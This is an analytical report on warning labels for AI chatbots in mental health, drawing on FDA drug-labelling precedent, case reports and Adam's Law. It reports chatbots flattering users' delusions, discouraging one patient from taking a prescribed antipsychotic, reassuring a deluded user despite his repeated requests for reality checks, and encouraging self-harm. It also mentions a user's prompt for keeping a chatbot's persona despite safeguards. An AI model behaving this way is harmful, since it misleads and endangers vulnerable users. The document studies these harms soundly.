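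### People with psychosis or mania

The case for a warning is strongest for people in or near a first psychotic episode, who made up 17 of the 28 patients with AI-associated psychosis at Vanderbilt. Several of the FDA's seven considerations support a causal link. Reports come from several countries, sycophancy is a plausible mechanism, and different chatbots reinforced delusions in simulated conversations. The Medical Republic's *Paranoid?* reports that in the Danish study of psychiatric records, intensive, prolonged use appeared to worsen symptoms, particularly in patients prone to delusions or mania.

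The other considerations offer less support. No controlled trial has compared how often psychosis worsens with and without a chatbot. Heavy use may be an early symptom of the illness, which makes both the timing and the apparent effect of dose hard to interpret. The evidence is reasonable, but the causal link is not well established.

Østergaard, who led the Danish study, similarly argues in NR Times' *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns* that enough is now known to call chatbots "risky" for people with a severe mental illness such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. This amounts to a warning, but his study does not support a claim that the risk outweighs every benefit, since Healthcare in Europe reports that some of the patients used chatbots in ways that may have been constructive.

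There is almost no evidence that emotional support from a chatbot helps people with psychosis. Only five of the German outpatients had a psychotic disorder, and two of those had used a chatbot for their mental health. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a 2026 review, cites a commentary by Keshavan and colleagues that supports generative AI only as a clinician-supervised supplement for people who have serious mental illness or are at risk of psychosis.

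Most people "near" a first episode have no diagnosis, so a warning for them would have to describe signs that they or a relative could recognise, such as sleeping very little or becoming convinced of a special mission. Even among people whom specialists classify as at high risk, only about a quarter develop psychosis within three years, according to a 2021 meta-analysis by Gonzalo Salazar de Pablo and colleagues.

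Mania comes closest to justifying a contraindication. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a man in his thirties who asked ChatGPT about his condition before and after he reached a London emergency department. It gave some sensible advice, such as to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. But it also suggested ways to promote his spiritual revelations and discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic his doctors had prescribed. He declined the drug, citing the chatbot's advice.

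Hospital staff then wrote "no ChatGPT" into his care plan, and he improved over two weeks. Improvement after stopping a drug would count as a positive dechallenge, but he had also stopped taking psilocybin, ketamine and cocaine, begun to sleep and accepted olanzapine. He later agreed to keep the restriction. After recovering, he wrote that he had become attached to the chatbot and started ignoring his family, friends and doctors.

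Manic episodes usually last weeks or months, so the patient loses little from a temporary ban, while bad advice during that time can lead to job loss or delay treatment. If better studies confirm that chatbots prolong episodes or keep patients from treatment, a contraindication limited to acute mania would be justified. At present, the evidence supports only a warning to stop using chatbots during an episode. Clinicians can still ban an individual patient from using them, as the London team did, because they can weigh that patient's chat logs and circumstances.

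### People who are suicidal

Frances and Ramos are right that chatbots can respond dangerously to suicidal users. In logs examined by Moore and colleagues, chatbots encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 10% of replies to messages about suicide or self-harm. In a test by Pichowicz and colleagues, cited in the 2026 review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, none of 29 commercially available chatbots gave an adequate crisis response.

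However, some suicidal people report that a chatbot helped them. The same review cites a survey by Maples and colleagues in which 3% of Replika users said it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. Seventeen of the German outpatients described using chatbots in high-risk situations such as acute distress or suicidal thoughts, and one wanted "someone to talk to" while planning an attempt. Neither study shows that a chatbot prevented a death. Replika's users had chosen a companion product, and they may have misjudged why their suicidal thoughts stopped.

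Even so, the FDA's test refers to any potential benefit to any patient, and these accounts make a benefit plausible for some. It also matters what a person would do without the chatbot. A chatbot is a poor substitute for a crisis counsellor, but for someone who would otherwise be alone, a mediocre reply that includes a helpline number could be better than none. Nobody has compared outcomes between suicidal people who had access to a chatbot and similar people who did not.

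Antidepressants are a useful precedent. In 2004 the FDA ordered a boxed warning after pooled trials in children and adolescents found suicidal thoughts or behaviour in about 4% of those taking the drugs, compared with 2% of those on placebo. Despite this randomised evidence of harm, which nobody has for chatbots, the FDA did not contraindicate antidepressants for suicidal patients, because some of them need treatment for depression. The evidence on chatbots likewise supports a warning, which should tell people to contact a crisis service and not to rely on a chatbot alone.

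### Minors

*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) cites a national survey of almost 11,000 people aged 13 to 17 in which 25% had used chatbots for support. In the United States, nearly a fifth of people aged 12 to 21 sought mental health advice from a chatbot in 2025, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026).

The evidence that chatbots harm minors consists mainly of individual cases, including the deaths of Sewell Setzer III and Adam Raine. Aquilina describes a 13-year-old girl who came to hospital with delusions and hallucinations. Over three months she had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot, which falsely told her that her crush returned her feelings and suggested she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever and had not slept for a week, so an infection or the lack of sleep may have contributed to her symptoms.

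Minors are plausibly more vulnerable than adults. The American Psychological Association warns that young people may trust AI too much and see it as more human than it is. But no study has shown that the same conversations harm 15-year-olds more often than 25-year-olds. Minors also use chatbots for homework and practical questions, and the association accepts that a chatbot may be the only private outlet for a teenager in an unsafe home.

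Age alone does not justify a contraindication or, on present evidence, a separate warning. It would be better to borrow a statement that drug labels can include in their section on paediatric use, that safety and effectiveness in children "have not been established". Parents would then know that evidence is missing, without being led to think that the product is either safe or harmful. A legislature may still restrict minors' access as a precaution, since it does not have to meet the FDA's standard for a label.

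### Person, use, pattern or feature

The evidence supports advice based on a diagnosis only for psychosis and mania, and only as a warning. Such advice would still reach many people who may not need it, such as a man with well-controlled schizophrenia who uses a chatbot to translate recipes. It would also miss others, such as a woman in the first week of a psychotic episode who would not know that it applied to her.

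Advising people against particular uses is better supported than advising them to avoid chatbots altogether. People can be told not to replace a therapist with a chatbot or follow its advice on medication over a doctor's. This addresses what went wrong in several reported cases, and people can still use chatbots for harmless tasks such as finding recipes. GAO reports that, as of November 2026, the US FDA had not authorised any chatbot for mental health care.

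People may not notice when their use changes. In *Unequal Benefits, Unequal Harms*, a 2026 discussion paper for the UK charity Centre for Mental Health, Gilbert describes asking ChatGPT whether his symptoms could come from reducing an anti-anxiety medicine. He found the answer useful, but within weeks he was asking for reassurance throughout the day and exploring a theory that his eye movements caused his anxiety. His therapist told him to stop. He now uses ChatGPT again, mostly for feedback on his day, and believes he has become better at recognising unhelpful replies.

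Gilbert might have benefited from advice about patterns of use. The American Psychological Association lists preferring a chatbot to people, hiding one's use of it and spending excessive time with it as signs of over-reliance. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that risk builds over days or weeks and seldom appears at a single tipping point. Most of the supporting studies are correlational. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026), which covered 119 articles, found that dependent use is associated with mental health symptoms, but people with more symptoms may seek more support.

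Uncertainty about cause matters less here than it does for other advice. If long conversations at night make people ill, cutting them down prevents harm, and if they are an early sign of illness, noticing them is a reason to see a doctor. Cutting them down also makes sense because lack of sleep can itself trigger mania. Researchers cannot yet say how much use is too much, so any specific limit on a label, such as two hours a day, would be arbitrary.

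Advice about features has the least evidence. The American Psychological Association recommends that developers limit a chatbot's memory so that users do not feel they are in a continuous relationship. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the advisory does not compare outcomes with memory on and off, and Gilbert found ChatGPT's references to earlier conversations "extremely helpful". This advice would be the easiest for companies to test. They could switch memory off for a random sample of consenting users and compare how their use and well-being changed.

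### A sample label

The best model for a chatbot label is the Drug Facts panel, which the FDA has used for non-prescription medicines since 1999. *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels* (2025) notes that these panels use everyday language because patients read them without a clinician. Given the evidence available in December 2026, a label for a general-purpose chatbot might contain these lines.

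| Line on the label | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|
| **Uses:** writing, translation, general information and everyday tasks. Not authorised to diagnose or treat mental illness. | Strong for the second sentence, which states the regulatory position in the US. |
| **Do not use:** no known contraindications. | None of the four groups meets the FDA's test. |
| **Psychosis and mania:** if you have had either, do not use this product to explore unusual beliefs. If you are sleeping very little or feel you have a special mission, stop using it and see a doctor. | Moderate. Health records, case reports and simulated conversations agree, but nobody has proved cause. |
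| **Suicidal thoughts:** contact a crisis line or emergency service. Do not rely on this product alone. | Strong that replies are unreliable. None on whether chatbots raise or lower the number of suicides. |
| **Medicines:** do not start, stop or change one because of a reply from this product. | Limited. A few case and press reports. |
| **Signs of a problem:** losing sleep, hiding your use, or preferring this product to people. If you notice these, cut down and tell someone you trust. | Limited for lost sleep and withdrawal from people. Expert opinion for hiding use. |
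| **Under 18:** safety has not been established. | Accurate, because the studies are missing. |
| **Memory:** switch it off if you feel attached to this product. | Expert opinion only. |
| **Possible harms:** stronger delusions, dependence, bad medical advice. Frequency unknown. | Case reports and records, without a rate among users. |

Under the FDA's rules, the line on memory would probably have to be removed, because nobody has shown that memory causes harm. The line on contraindications could also mislead. Doctors know that "None" means no situation has met a strict legal test, but an ordinary reader may think the product is safe for everyone. A company writing for the public would do better to leave it out.

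### Stigma, discrimination and access to care

A label that singles out people with schizophrenia could suggest that they cannot be trusted with a tool other people use at work. It might also discourage them from telling their doctors about their chatbot use, which many clinicians already fail to ask about. Defenders of such labels can reply that drug labels routinely name illnesses, and that withholding a known risk from the people who face it would be worse. The sample label is meant to reduce the problem by naming an experience and an action, and by not advising against ordinary uses.

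Clinicians speaking privately with a patient can also give more specific advice than a public label can. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* (2026) proposes that they ask why the patient uses AI, how attached the patient has become to it, and how it affects the patient's daily life and sense of reality. Two people with the same diagnosis could then receive different advice.

Discrimination is a more serious objection to excluding people than to printing a warning, which excludes nobody. The Americans with Disabilities Act limits when businesses open to the public can use eligibility criteria that screen out disabled people. Federal rules allow safety requirements only if they are based on actual risks, not speculation or stereotypes. Courts disagree about whether this part of the law covers services that exist only online. The screening that Frances and Ramos propose could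 exclude many people, depending on what a company did with the results.

Screening would probably exclude mostly people who are not ill. Suppose 1% of users have had a psychotic disorder, and a questionnaire correctly flags 90% of them but also flags 10% of everyone else. Among 10,000 users, it would flag 90 people correctly and 990 wrongly, so about 92% of those flagged would never have had the disorder. Frances and Ramos would also screen for social isolation and belief in conspiracy theories, which are not illnesses and are far more common than psychosis.

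The objection about access is the hardest to answer. *Between Help and Harm* (2026) reports that nearly half the world's people live in countries with fewer than one psychiatrist per 100,000 people. Gilbert notes emerging evidence that people who face barriers to care, such as long waits, use AI for their mental health especially often. Advising them to see a professional instead may leave them without help.

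The American Psychological Association draws the opposite conclusion from the same shortage. It says people with no alternative may be more likely to become dependent on a chatbot, and it calls favouring unregulated chatbots over investment in human care "an abdication of our responsibility". People also turn to chatbots for reasons other than a lack of care. About three in ten of the German outpatients had used one for their mental health, and the share was similar among those in therapy, those who had been in therapy before and those who had never had any.

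The strength of the access objection depends on whether the chatbot helps the person. A small trial suggests that a chatbot might help someone with mild depression who is on a waiting list, so advising that person not to use one could do harm. For someone in a manic episode, there is no evidence that a chatbot helps, and there is a risk that it will discourage treatment. A shortage of psychiatrists makes that risk worse because there may be nobody to correct the chatbot's advice.

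## With no prescriber, who acts on a warning?

The sample label tells people to stop using the chatbot and see a doctor if they are sleeping very little or feel they have a special mission. Chatbot users have to apply these warnings on their own, whereas a doctor would do most of this for a prescription drug. Prescribers know the patient's illnesses and other medicines, or can look them up, and they compare these with the label before prescribing. Later they ask about side effects, and they can stop the treatment by refusing to renew it.

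Doctors act on warnings imperfectly. Cisapride, a heartburn drug, could cause dangerous heart rhythms in people who had certain illnesses or took certain other medicines. The FDA strengthened the drug's contraindications in June 1998, and the manufacturer wrote to doctors about them. Walter Smalley and colleagues compared prescribing at three sites in the years before and after the change. The share of users with a contraindication fell from 26% to 24% at the first site, from 30% to 28% at the second and from 60% to 58% at the third. Any substitute for a prescriber should be judged against this record rather than against an ideal doctor.

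### The learned intermediary doctrine

Manufacturers normally have to warn the people who use their products. Most US states follow the learned intermediary doctrine, which lets a prescription drug's manufacturer meet this duty by adequately warning the doctor, who then decides what to tell the patient. The reasoning is that a doctor can weigh the drug's risks against the needs of a particular patient, whom the manufacturer has never met. A federal appeals court used the phrase "learned intermediary" in 1966.

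Courts have made exceptions where no doctor does this. In 1968 a federal appeals court held that the maker of a polio vaccine had to make sure warnings reached the people receiving it at a mass clinic, because nobody there assessed them individually. In 1999 New Jersey's highest court held that a company advertising a contraceptive implant directly to women could not rely on warning doctors alone, although few other states have followed.

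Chatbot operators market to the public, and no professional decides whether a particular person should use the product. The operators could hardly claim to have warned an intermediary, so any duty to warn would be owed to the user or, for a child, perhaps to a parent.

### How the FDA tests nonprescription labels

Nonprescription drugs are a closer comparison for chatbots, since people buy them "without a learned intermediary" (FDA, *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products*, 2010). Federal law requires their labels to use wording that ordinary people are likely to read and understand. The FDA recommends writing the labels at the reading level of a 10- or 11-year-old, and it can require companies to test them.

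In a label comprehension study, participants read the label and answer questions about hypothetical people, such as whether a pregnant woman may take the drug. They can look back at the label freely. The company sets a target percentage of correct answers for each important message in advance, often 90% for the most serious ones. A message passes only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is above the target, so a lucky result in a small sample is not enough.

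A self-selection study asks participants whether they could use a drug themselves. The FDA's *Self-Selection Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2013) recommends starting with an open question such as "Is it okay for you to use this medication?" Interviewers ask about medical history only afterwards, because a question about diabetes, for example, would hint at the right answer. Each participant then falls into one of four cells.

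| | Drug is suitable | Drug is unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| **Chooses to use it** | A (correct) | B (incorrect) |
| **Chooses not to** | C (incorrect) | D (correct) |

Overall accuracy is (A + D) / (A + B + C + D). If the main danger is that unsuitable people will take the drug, D / (B + D) is more informative.

Opill is the first daily contraceptive pill sold without a prescription in the United States. Sober, Bradford and colleagues, in *Evaluation of consumer self-selection*, report that the pill was unsuitable for 102 of 1,772 participants, 36 of whom wrongly thought they could take it. The label therefore worked for 98% of all participants, but for only 65% of the people it was meant to keep away. The researchers consider harm unlikely, partly because the pill's benefits outweighed any theoretical risk for most of the 36.

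People did much better when they already had a diagnosis. In a separate study of 206 people with a history of breast cancer, 97% correctly answered that the pill was not for them. But the FDA (2023) noted in a briefing for its advisers that more than half of the participants who had unexplained vaginal bleeding and had not discussed it with a doctor thought they could take the pill. Such bleeding can be a sign of cancer. This subgroup was small, and only 5% of participants in the breast cancer study had limited literacy, while the FDA asks for about a third. Even so, a chatbot warning would have the same problem with people who are becoming ill and don't know it.

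The last type, an actual-use study, follows people as they use the drug at home. In Opill's study, about a third of participants had improbable dosing records, and some reported taking more tablets than they had received. The FDA still approved the pill in July 2023 because it weighs missed targets as part of an overall judgment and doesn't treat them as "hard stops". Chatbot researchers could largely avoid inaccurate self-reports, since an operator's logs record use directly.

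### Adding a questionnaire

In December 2024 the FDA's *Nonprescription Drug Product With an Additional Condition for Nonprescription Use* created a way to sell some drugs without a prescription if buyers first complete an extra step. The company has to show that the label alone is inadequate and that the extra step works, and it must report failures of the step once the drug is on sale. Walther, in *Overview of Proposed Rule*, gives two examples of such a step: a set of questions in a mobile app, and a video followed by questions that check whether the buyer understood it. According to the FDA's *7 Things to Know About the Nonprescription Drug Product*, the agency has not yet approved any drug this way.

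The best-known test of the idea involves a statin. Earlier attempts to sell statins without a prescription failed because regulators worried that unsuitable people would take them, according to PACE-CME's *Web application aids consumers in self-assessment of statin eligibility* (2024). In the TACTiC trial, 1,196 people used a web app that calculated their ten-year risk of heart disease and told them whether they qualified. Healio's *Web app can help patients determine if they qualify for a statin* (2024) reports that 90.7% reached the same answer as a clinician (95% confidence interval 88.9% to 92.3%). The lower end of that interval would have narrowly missed a 90% target. The result may be optimistic, because only 4.1% of participants had limited literacy, according to the American College of Cardiology's *TACTiC* (2024).

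A chatbot operator could ask new users similar questions, but the answers would be less reliable. The statin app relied on measurements such as cholesterol and blood pressure, and psychosis has no equivalent measurement. A questionnaire at sign-up would also miss anyone who became ill six months later. Asking again after several hours of conversation at night would be better timed, though by then some users might no longer answer accurately.

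### A self-selection study for a chatbot warning

If an operator wanted to test the sample label's line on psychosis and mania, researchers could recruit people who have recovered from an episode of either and people whom specialist clinics are assessing for a possible first episode. All would need to be well enough to consent. Each group should include 200 people to whom the warning applies, about a third of them with limited literacy.

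Participants would read the warning on a phone. An interviewer would then ask, "Is it okay for you to use this chatbot to explore an idea that has been on your mind lately?" and then "Why do you say that?" The interviewer would next ask whether it is okay to use the chatbot for a job application. Afterwards, a clinician who had not seen the answers would ask about sleep, mood and beliefs, and decide whether the warning applied to the idea the participant had in mind.

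The main result would be D / (B + D), the share of people who said no to the first question among those who should have. With 200 such people and a 90% target, the warning would pass if at most 11 answered wrongly. Eleven wrong answers would mean 94.5% were correct, which puts the lower end of the exact confidence interval just above 90%.

The warning could also discourage safe uses of the chatbot. If many recovered patients thought they could no longer use it for a job application, they would lose something useful without being any safer. Researchers should set a target in advance for how many patients misunderstand the warning in this way, too.

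The warning might well pass testing among recovered patients and fail among people in a possible first episode. It would still belong on the label, but someone other than the user would have to act on it when the user was falling ill. Even if it passed in both groups, that would be only modest evidence, because it is easier to answer carefully in an interview than alone at 3 a.m. The next step would be to show the warning to a random half of consenting users and compare the two halves' chatbot use, sleep and contact with doctors over several months.

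### Would someone with developing delusions recognise the warning?

The FDA requires self-selection studies partly because some people understand a label but do not realise that it applies to them. Psychosis can itself prevent this realisation. Psychiatrists call awareness of one's own illness "insight". In 1994 Xavier Amador and colleagues reported that nearly 60% of patients with schizophrenia were moderately to severely unaware that they had a mental disorder. Relatives and partners who contacted the Human Line Project mentioned loss of insight far more often than users did.

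People often lose insight gradually, so a warning is most likely to work early. Psychiatric Times' *The Trial of ChatGPT* (2025) describes Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old Canadian who spent more than 300 hours in three weeks discussing mathematics with ChatGPT and became convinced that he had made groundbreaking discoveries. According to *The New York Times*, he asked the chatbot for a reality check more than 50 times, and it kept reassuring him. He evidently had doubts that a good warning could have reinforced.

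Such a warning should describe signs that people can notice without first accepting that they are ill. People can more easily admit to sleeping four hours a night than to being deluded. This will not always work, because people in a manic episode may feel wonderful on four hours of sleep. Brooks's friends noticed that he was sleeping less and pulling away from them, which is a reason to address the warning to relatives and friends too.

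### When a warning has the wrong effect

A warning can change behaviour in unintended ways, as the boxed warning that the FDA ordered for antidepressants in 2004 did. The FDA wanted doctors to watch children and adolescents closely for suicidal thoughts, especially at the start of treatment. In 2007 it extended the warning to adults up to age 24.

Christine Lu and colleagues (2014) studied members of 11 US health plans and found that, in the second year after the warnings, antidepressant use was 31% below the earlier trend among adolescents and 24% below it among young adults. The warning's main recommendation was closer monitoring, but Elaine Morrato and colleagues (2008) reported that young patients starting treatment saw clinicians no more often than before.

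The effect on suicide is disputed. Robert Gibbons and colleagues reported in 2007 that the US youth suicide rate rose 14% between 2003 and 2004. Critics replied that most of the fall in prescribing came too late to have caused that rise. Lu and colleagues found no change in deaths by suicide, but poisonings with psychiatric drugs, their proxy for suicide attempts, rose about 22% among adolescents and 34% among young adults. Catherine Barber and colleagues objected that such poisonings are a poor proxy and that other national data on self-harm showed no similar increase.

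In 2020 Lu and others estimated that the warnings may have contributed to almost 6,000 additional suicides among young people by 2010. This assumes that the suicide rate would otherwise have kept falling as it had before 2004, and many other things affect suicide. Stephen Soumerai and colleagues concluded in a 2024 review that the most rigorous studies consistently pointed to harm, although some of the reviewers had also worked on the studies under review. It is well established that treatment fell, but not that suicides rose as a result.

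A chatbot warning could backfire in the same way if suicidal users stopped confiding in the chatbot without contacting a crisis service instead. Parents might take away a teenager's phone without asking what the conversations were about. The loss may be smaller than with antidepressants, which have been shown to help some young people. The evidence that chatbots help suicidal users is mainly personal accounts.

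Most experiments with chatbot warnings have concerned wrong answers, not mental illness. In 2025 Jessica Bo and colleagues gave 400 people logic and estimation problems with advice from a language model, and tested three ways to discourage overreliance, including a disclaimer. All three reduced overreliance but generally did not help people judge when the advice was right, so participants also rejected some good advice.

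Many laws require chatbots to remind users that they are not human. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that these reminders could make lonely users, who usually know this already, feel more alone. Their argument is plausible but isn't based on a trial.

### Who could take the prescriber's place?

Several people and systems could do part of the prescriber's job.

| Substitute | What it must know | Likely errors | Privacy cost |
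|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's age prediction | Stated age and patterns of use | Treats some adults as minors and some minors as adults | Profiling of all users, and a selfie or identity document from some |
| Operator's risk detection | What the user writes, ideally over weeks | Flags fiction and jokes, misses guarded users | High: software and sometimes staff examine intimate conversations |
| Operating-system age signal | The age entered for the device account | False ages and shared devices | Low: the operator receives only an age bracket |
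| Parents | That the child uses a chatbot, and when something is wrong | Overreaction, inaction, or danger if the home is unsafe | High for the child, who loses a private outlet |
| Trusted contacts | The adult user's normal behaviour and early signs of illness | Misses signs, or the user withdraws consent when ill | Moderate: the user chooses the person and what to share |
| Clinicians | The patient's history and current chatbot use | Patients conceal things, and most users have no clinician | Low, unless patients hand over transcripts |
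| The chatbot | The current conversation and preferably earlier ones | Agrees with the user and hears only one side | Low if nothing leaves the conversation, higher with long-term memory |

Of the parties on this list, only operators could intervene for every user at any hour. OpenAI began rolling out age prediction for ChatGPT in January 2026, using signals such as how long an account has existed and when its owner is active. But operators have a conflict of interest that doctors mostly lack, because restricting heavy users may reduce the operators' revenue.

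Clinicians know the most about a patient's history, but they depend on what the patient tells them. According to court filings summarised in a Psychiatric Times article, Adam Raine told his therapist that he was not having suicidal thoughts, while his conversations with ChatGPT mentioned suicide more than 200 times. The article recommends that clinicians ask patients whether they have followed a chatbot's advice, and whether they have told it things they have not told their clinician or family. Patients may then agree to share transcripts.

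Trusted contacts are most promising for adults who have already had an episode. Some people with bipolar disorder agree with relatives, during a period when they are well, on what should happen if they relapse. They could include chatbots in such a plan, for example by letting a partner pause the account after several nights of heavy use. The decision would then not depend on the person recognizing that they are ill. Such plans offer little to people in a first episode, who have had no reason to make one.

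The chatbot is present when the user writes something alarming, but it is also the suspected source of the harm. In the London case, it discouraged the patient from taking his antipsychotic. Switching off its memory might reduce attachment but would make it harder for the chatbot to detect that someone's ideas had grown stranger over a month.

### Age checks in Adam's Law

California has written several of these substitutes into law for children. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, on 10 September 2026. It covers companion chatbots. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect that category to include some general-purpose chatbots. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its duties start that July.

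Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), operators can either determine each user's age or apply the protections for children to everyone.

An operator that checks ages must first use a signal from the user's device. Under a separate California law, operating systems ask for the user's age when someone sets up an account. When the user downloads and opens an app, its developer requests the signal and receives one of four age brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. The Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children* calls this "privacy protective", which is fair because the operator does not need a name or date of birth.

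The signal is only as accurate as the age someone typed in, so a 15-year-old using a parent's old tablet could appear to be an adult. Where the signal cannot establish age, particularly in a web browser, operators must meet the standard of an earlier law on social media. Eichen and Leong report that draft rules under that law would accept facial analysis, identity documents or cryptographic proof of age, but not a user's own declaration. These stricter checks are more accurate for people who would lie about their age, but they require users to give up more privacy. As drafted, the rules could require stronger proof of age from a teenager using a browser than from one using the app.

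Operators that admit children must switch off long-term memory and notifications by default, and limit use to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. If the operator concludes that a child is in real and immediate danger of suicide or self-harm, it must either alert a parent with a linked account, provided this would not endanger the child, or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. The device, the operator and the parent share the work of a prescriber, and this fails if the device reports the wrong age or the operator misses the threat.

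The law's definition of long-term memory also excludes information needed for a child's safety. An operator could therefore track warning signs without letting the chatbot build on earlier conversations. By 2028, operators must test whether children and parents can find and use the safety features, much as a drug company tests a label.

A similar check for psychiatric history would be far harder to build. A person's date of birth never changes and appears on official documents. A parent can confirm it, and software can estimate age from a face. No comparable document certifies that someone is free of psychosis. Diagnoses change, doctors disagree about them, and many people who are ill have never seen a psychiatrist. A signal that someone has had psychosis could also do serious damage if it leaked to an employer, whereas an age bracket reveals little.

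Even a search of complete medical records would miss most of the people at risk. Most of the Vanderbilt patients with AI-associated psychosis were having their first episode, so a search for earlier episodes would not have identified those patients.

The law's other option, protecting everyone, is therefore a more useful model for psychosis. An operator does not need to know who is ill to make its chatbot less flattering or have it suggest a break after hours of conversation at night. These measures also affect people who don't need them. A two-hour daily limit would be a nuisance for an adult who uses a chatbot at work, but that person would lose little if the chatbot stopped praising every idea.

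## What counts as the product and the dose when a chatbot can be used for anything?

A two-hour daily limit on a chatbot defines its dose as time spent using it. The product and dose are easier to define for a drug, because a tablet contains a known amount of a fixed substance that a regulator has approved for a stated purpose. Analysts can combine reports from thousands of patients because those patients all took the same substance.

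### One name, many versions

"ChatGPT" is the name of a service, and its operator can change the underlying model at any time, along with the system prompt, the hidden instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) recounts how OpenAI quietly updated its GPT-4o model in April 2025 and reversed the change about a week later, after users complained. A report of harm that named only "ChatGPT, April 2025" could refer to either version. One conversation can also involve several models. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it added a router, software that selects the model to answer each message.

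The system prompt can change a chatbot's behavior even when the model stays the same. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues gave two groups voice versions of GPT-4o with different system prompts, one professional and one emotionally engaging. Automated classifiers found empathy in 43% of the engaging version's messages and 29% of the professional version's.

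Users change the product too. GAO notes that there is no universal off switch for sycophancy, which depends on users' settings and prompts as well as the company's choices. One user in the logs that Moore and colleagues studied asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality despite safeguards, then pasted the message into multiple conversations and kept refining it. Because the user supplied this persona as text, the product's version number would not reveal it.

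### What biological medicines suggest

Manufacturers make biological medicines, such as vaccines and insulin, in living cells or organisms, and a small change in production can alter the medicine. In 1998 the maker of Eprex, a treatment for anaemia in people with kidney disease, replaced a stabilising protein in the version it sold outside the United States. Some patients then developed antibodies that shut down their production of red blood cells. Charles Bennett and colleagues counted 175 reported cases with Eprex up to April 2004, compared with 11 and 5 for two similar brands. If every report had identified the drug only by its generic name, epoetin, nobody could have seen this difference from the reports.

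European law asks governments to make sure that reports on biological medicines identify the brand and the batch, but most reports lack a batch number. An equivalent report for a chatbot would need more fields, and the user would know few of them.

| Field | What it separates | Who knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Service and access route | The operator's own app from another company's app running the same model | User |
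| Model version and date of last change | Behaviour before and after an update | Operator |
| System prompt version | Different instructions to the same model | Operator |
| Model that wrote each reply | Models that a router switched between | Operator |
| Test group | Versions that the operator was trying on different users at once | Operator |
| Memory, custom instructions and persona | One user's ChatGPT from another's | Both |
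| Text or voice | Two ways of using the same service | Both |
| Conversation identifier and time | One exchange from all others | Both |

If a user gave the conversation identifier, the operator could look up most of the other fields, including the version, prompt and settings, provided it had kept those records.

Some fields may turn out not to matter. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which giving the model access to a participant's earlier conversations did not change how engaging, likeable or helpful the participant found it. Recording a field that investigators later drop is still better than omitting one they need, because they cannot recover the missing data.

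Even a complete record would identify what a user received less precisely than a batch number does for a drug. Patients given the same batch receive the same substance, but two people using the same chatbot version read different text, because each reply depends on what they wrote and partly on chance. However, the transcript preserves exactly what the chatbot wrote, while investigators can rarely examine the tablet that a patient swallowed.

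Device regulators partly address changing software by letting manufacturers submit a "predetermined change control plan", which describes future updates in advance. At a meeting summarised in the FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre, called it nearly impossible to evaluate systems that change constantly. That is a strong objection to approving a chatbot once and for all, but surveillance requires only a record of which version was running when.

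### Four ways to measure the dose

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per day | Time taken from sleep, work and other people | What the conversation was about |
| Messages | Number of exchanges | One typed message can hold several questions that a voice user would ask one at a time |
| Session length | Long, unbroken conversations, in which safeguards may weaken | Many short conversations in a day |
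| Emotional intensity | Distress, attachment and personal disclosure | Calm conversations about a delusion, such as a supposed mathematical discovery |

Whether a study finds a link between chatbot use and psychosis risk can depend on how it measures use. Buck and Maheux (2026), in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, surveyed about 950 Americans aged 18 to 25. Among those who had used chatbots, people who scored high on a psychosis-risk questionnaire had 2.6 times the odds of using them several times a day and 2.1 times the odds of starting six or more conversations a day. They were not significantly more likely to have sessions longer than 30 minutes, so a regulator who tracked only session length would have missed the difference.

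Emotional intensity is the hardest of the four to measure. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, built 25 automated classifiers for cues such as seeking support or expressing affection, and applied them to the conversations of about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Most users rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. Only the top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few people showed some cues in more than half of their conversations, a pattern that an average across all users would hide.

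The apparent rate of a behaviour also depends on whether it is measured by user or by message. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an OpenAI estimate that 0.15% of weekly users but only 0.03% of messages show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, a fivefold difference.

Chatbots also differ in something like a drug's strength. Kirk's team altered the internal activity of one model to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Among 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, newer models were steadily more relationship-seeking on the same measure, so ten minutes with a recent model may be a stronger dose than ten minutes with an old one.

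### Does heavier use do more harm?

The best-known evidence comes from a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, described in both Fang's and Phang's papers. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier at the end, socialised less, and reported more emotional dependence and problematic use, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores.

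Longer use may not have caused the harm, because the researchers randomised the type of chatbot and conversation but let participants decide how long to continue. They also had no comparison group that went without a chatbot. Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited finished, and those who dropped out may have reacted differently.

The trial is also a poor guide to extreme use. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28. Allan Brooks, the Canadian who became convinced he had made mathematical discoveries, averaged about 14 hours a day, and no trial has tested anything near that amount.

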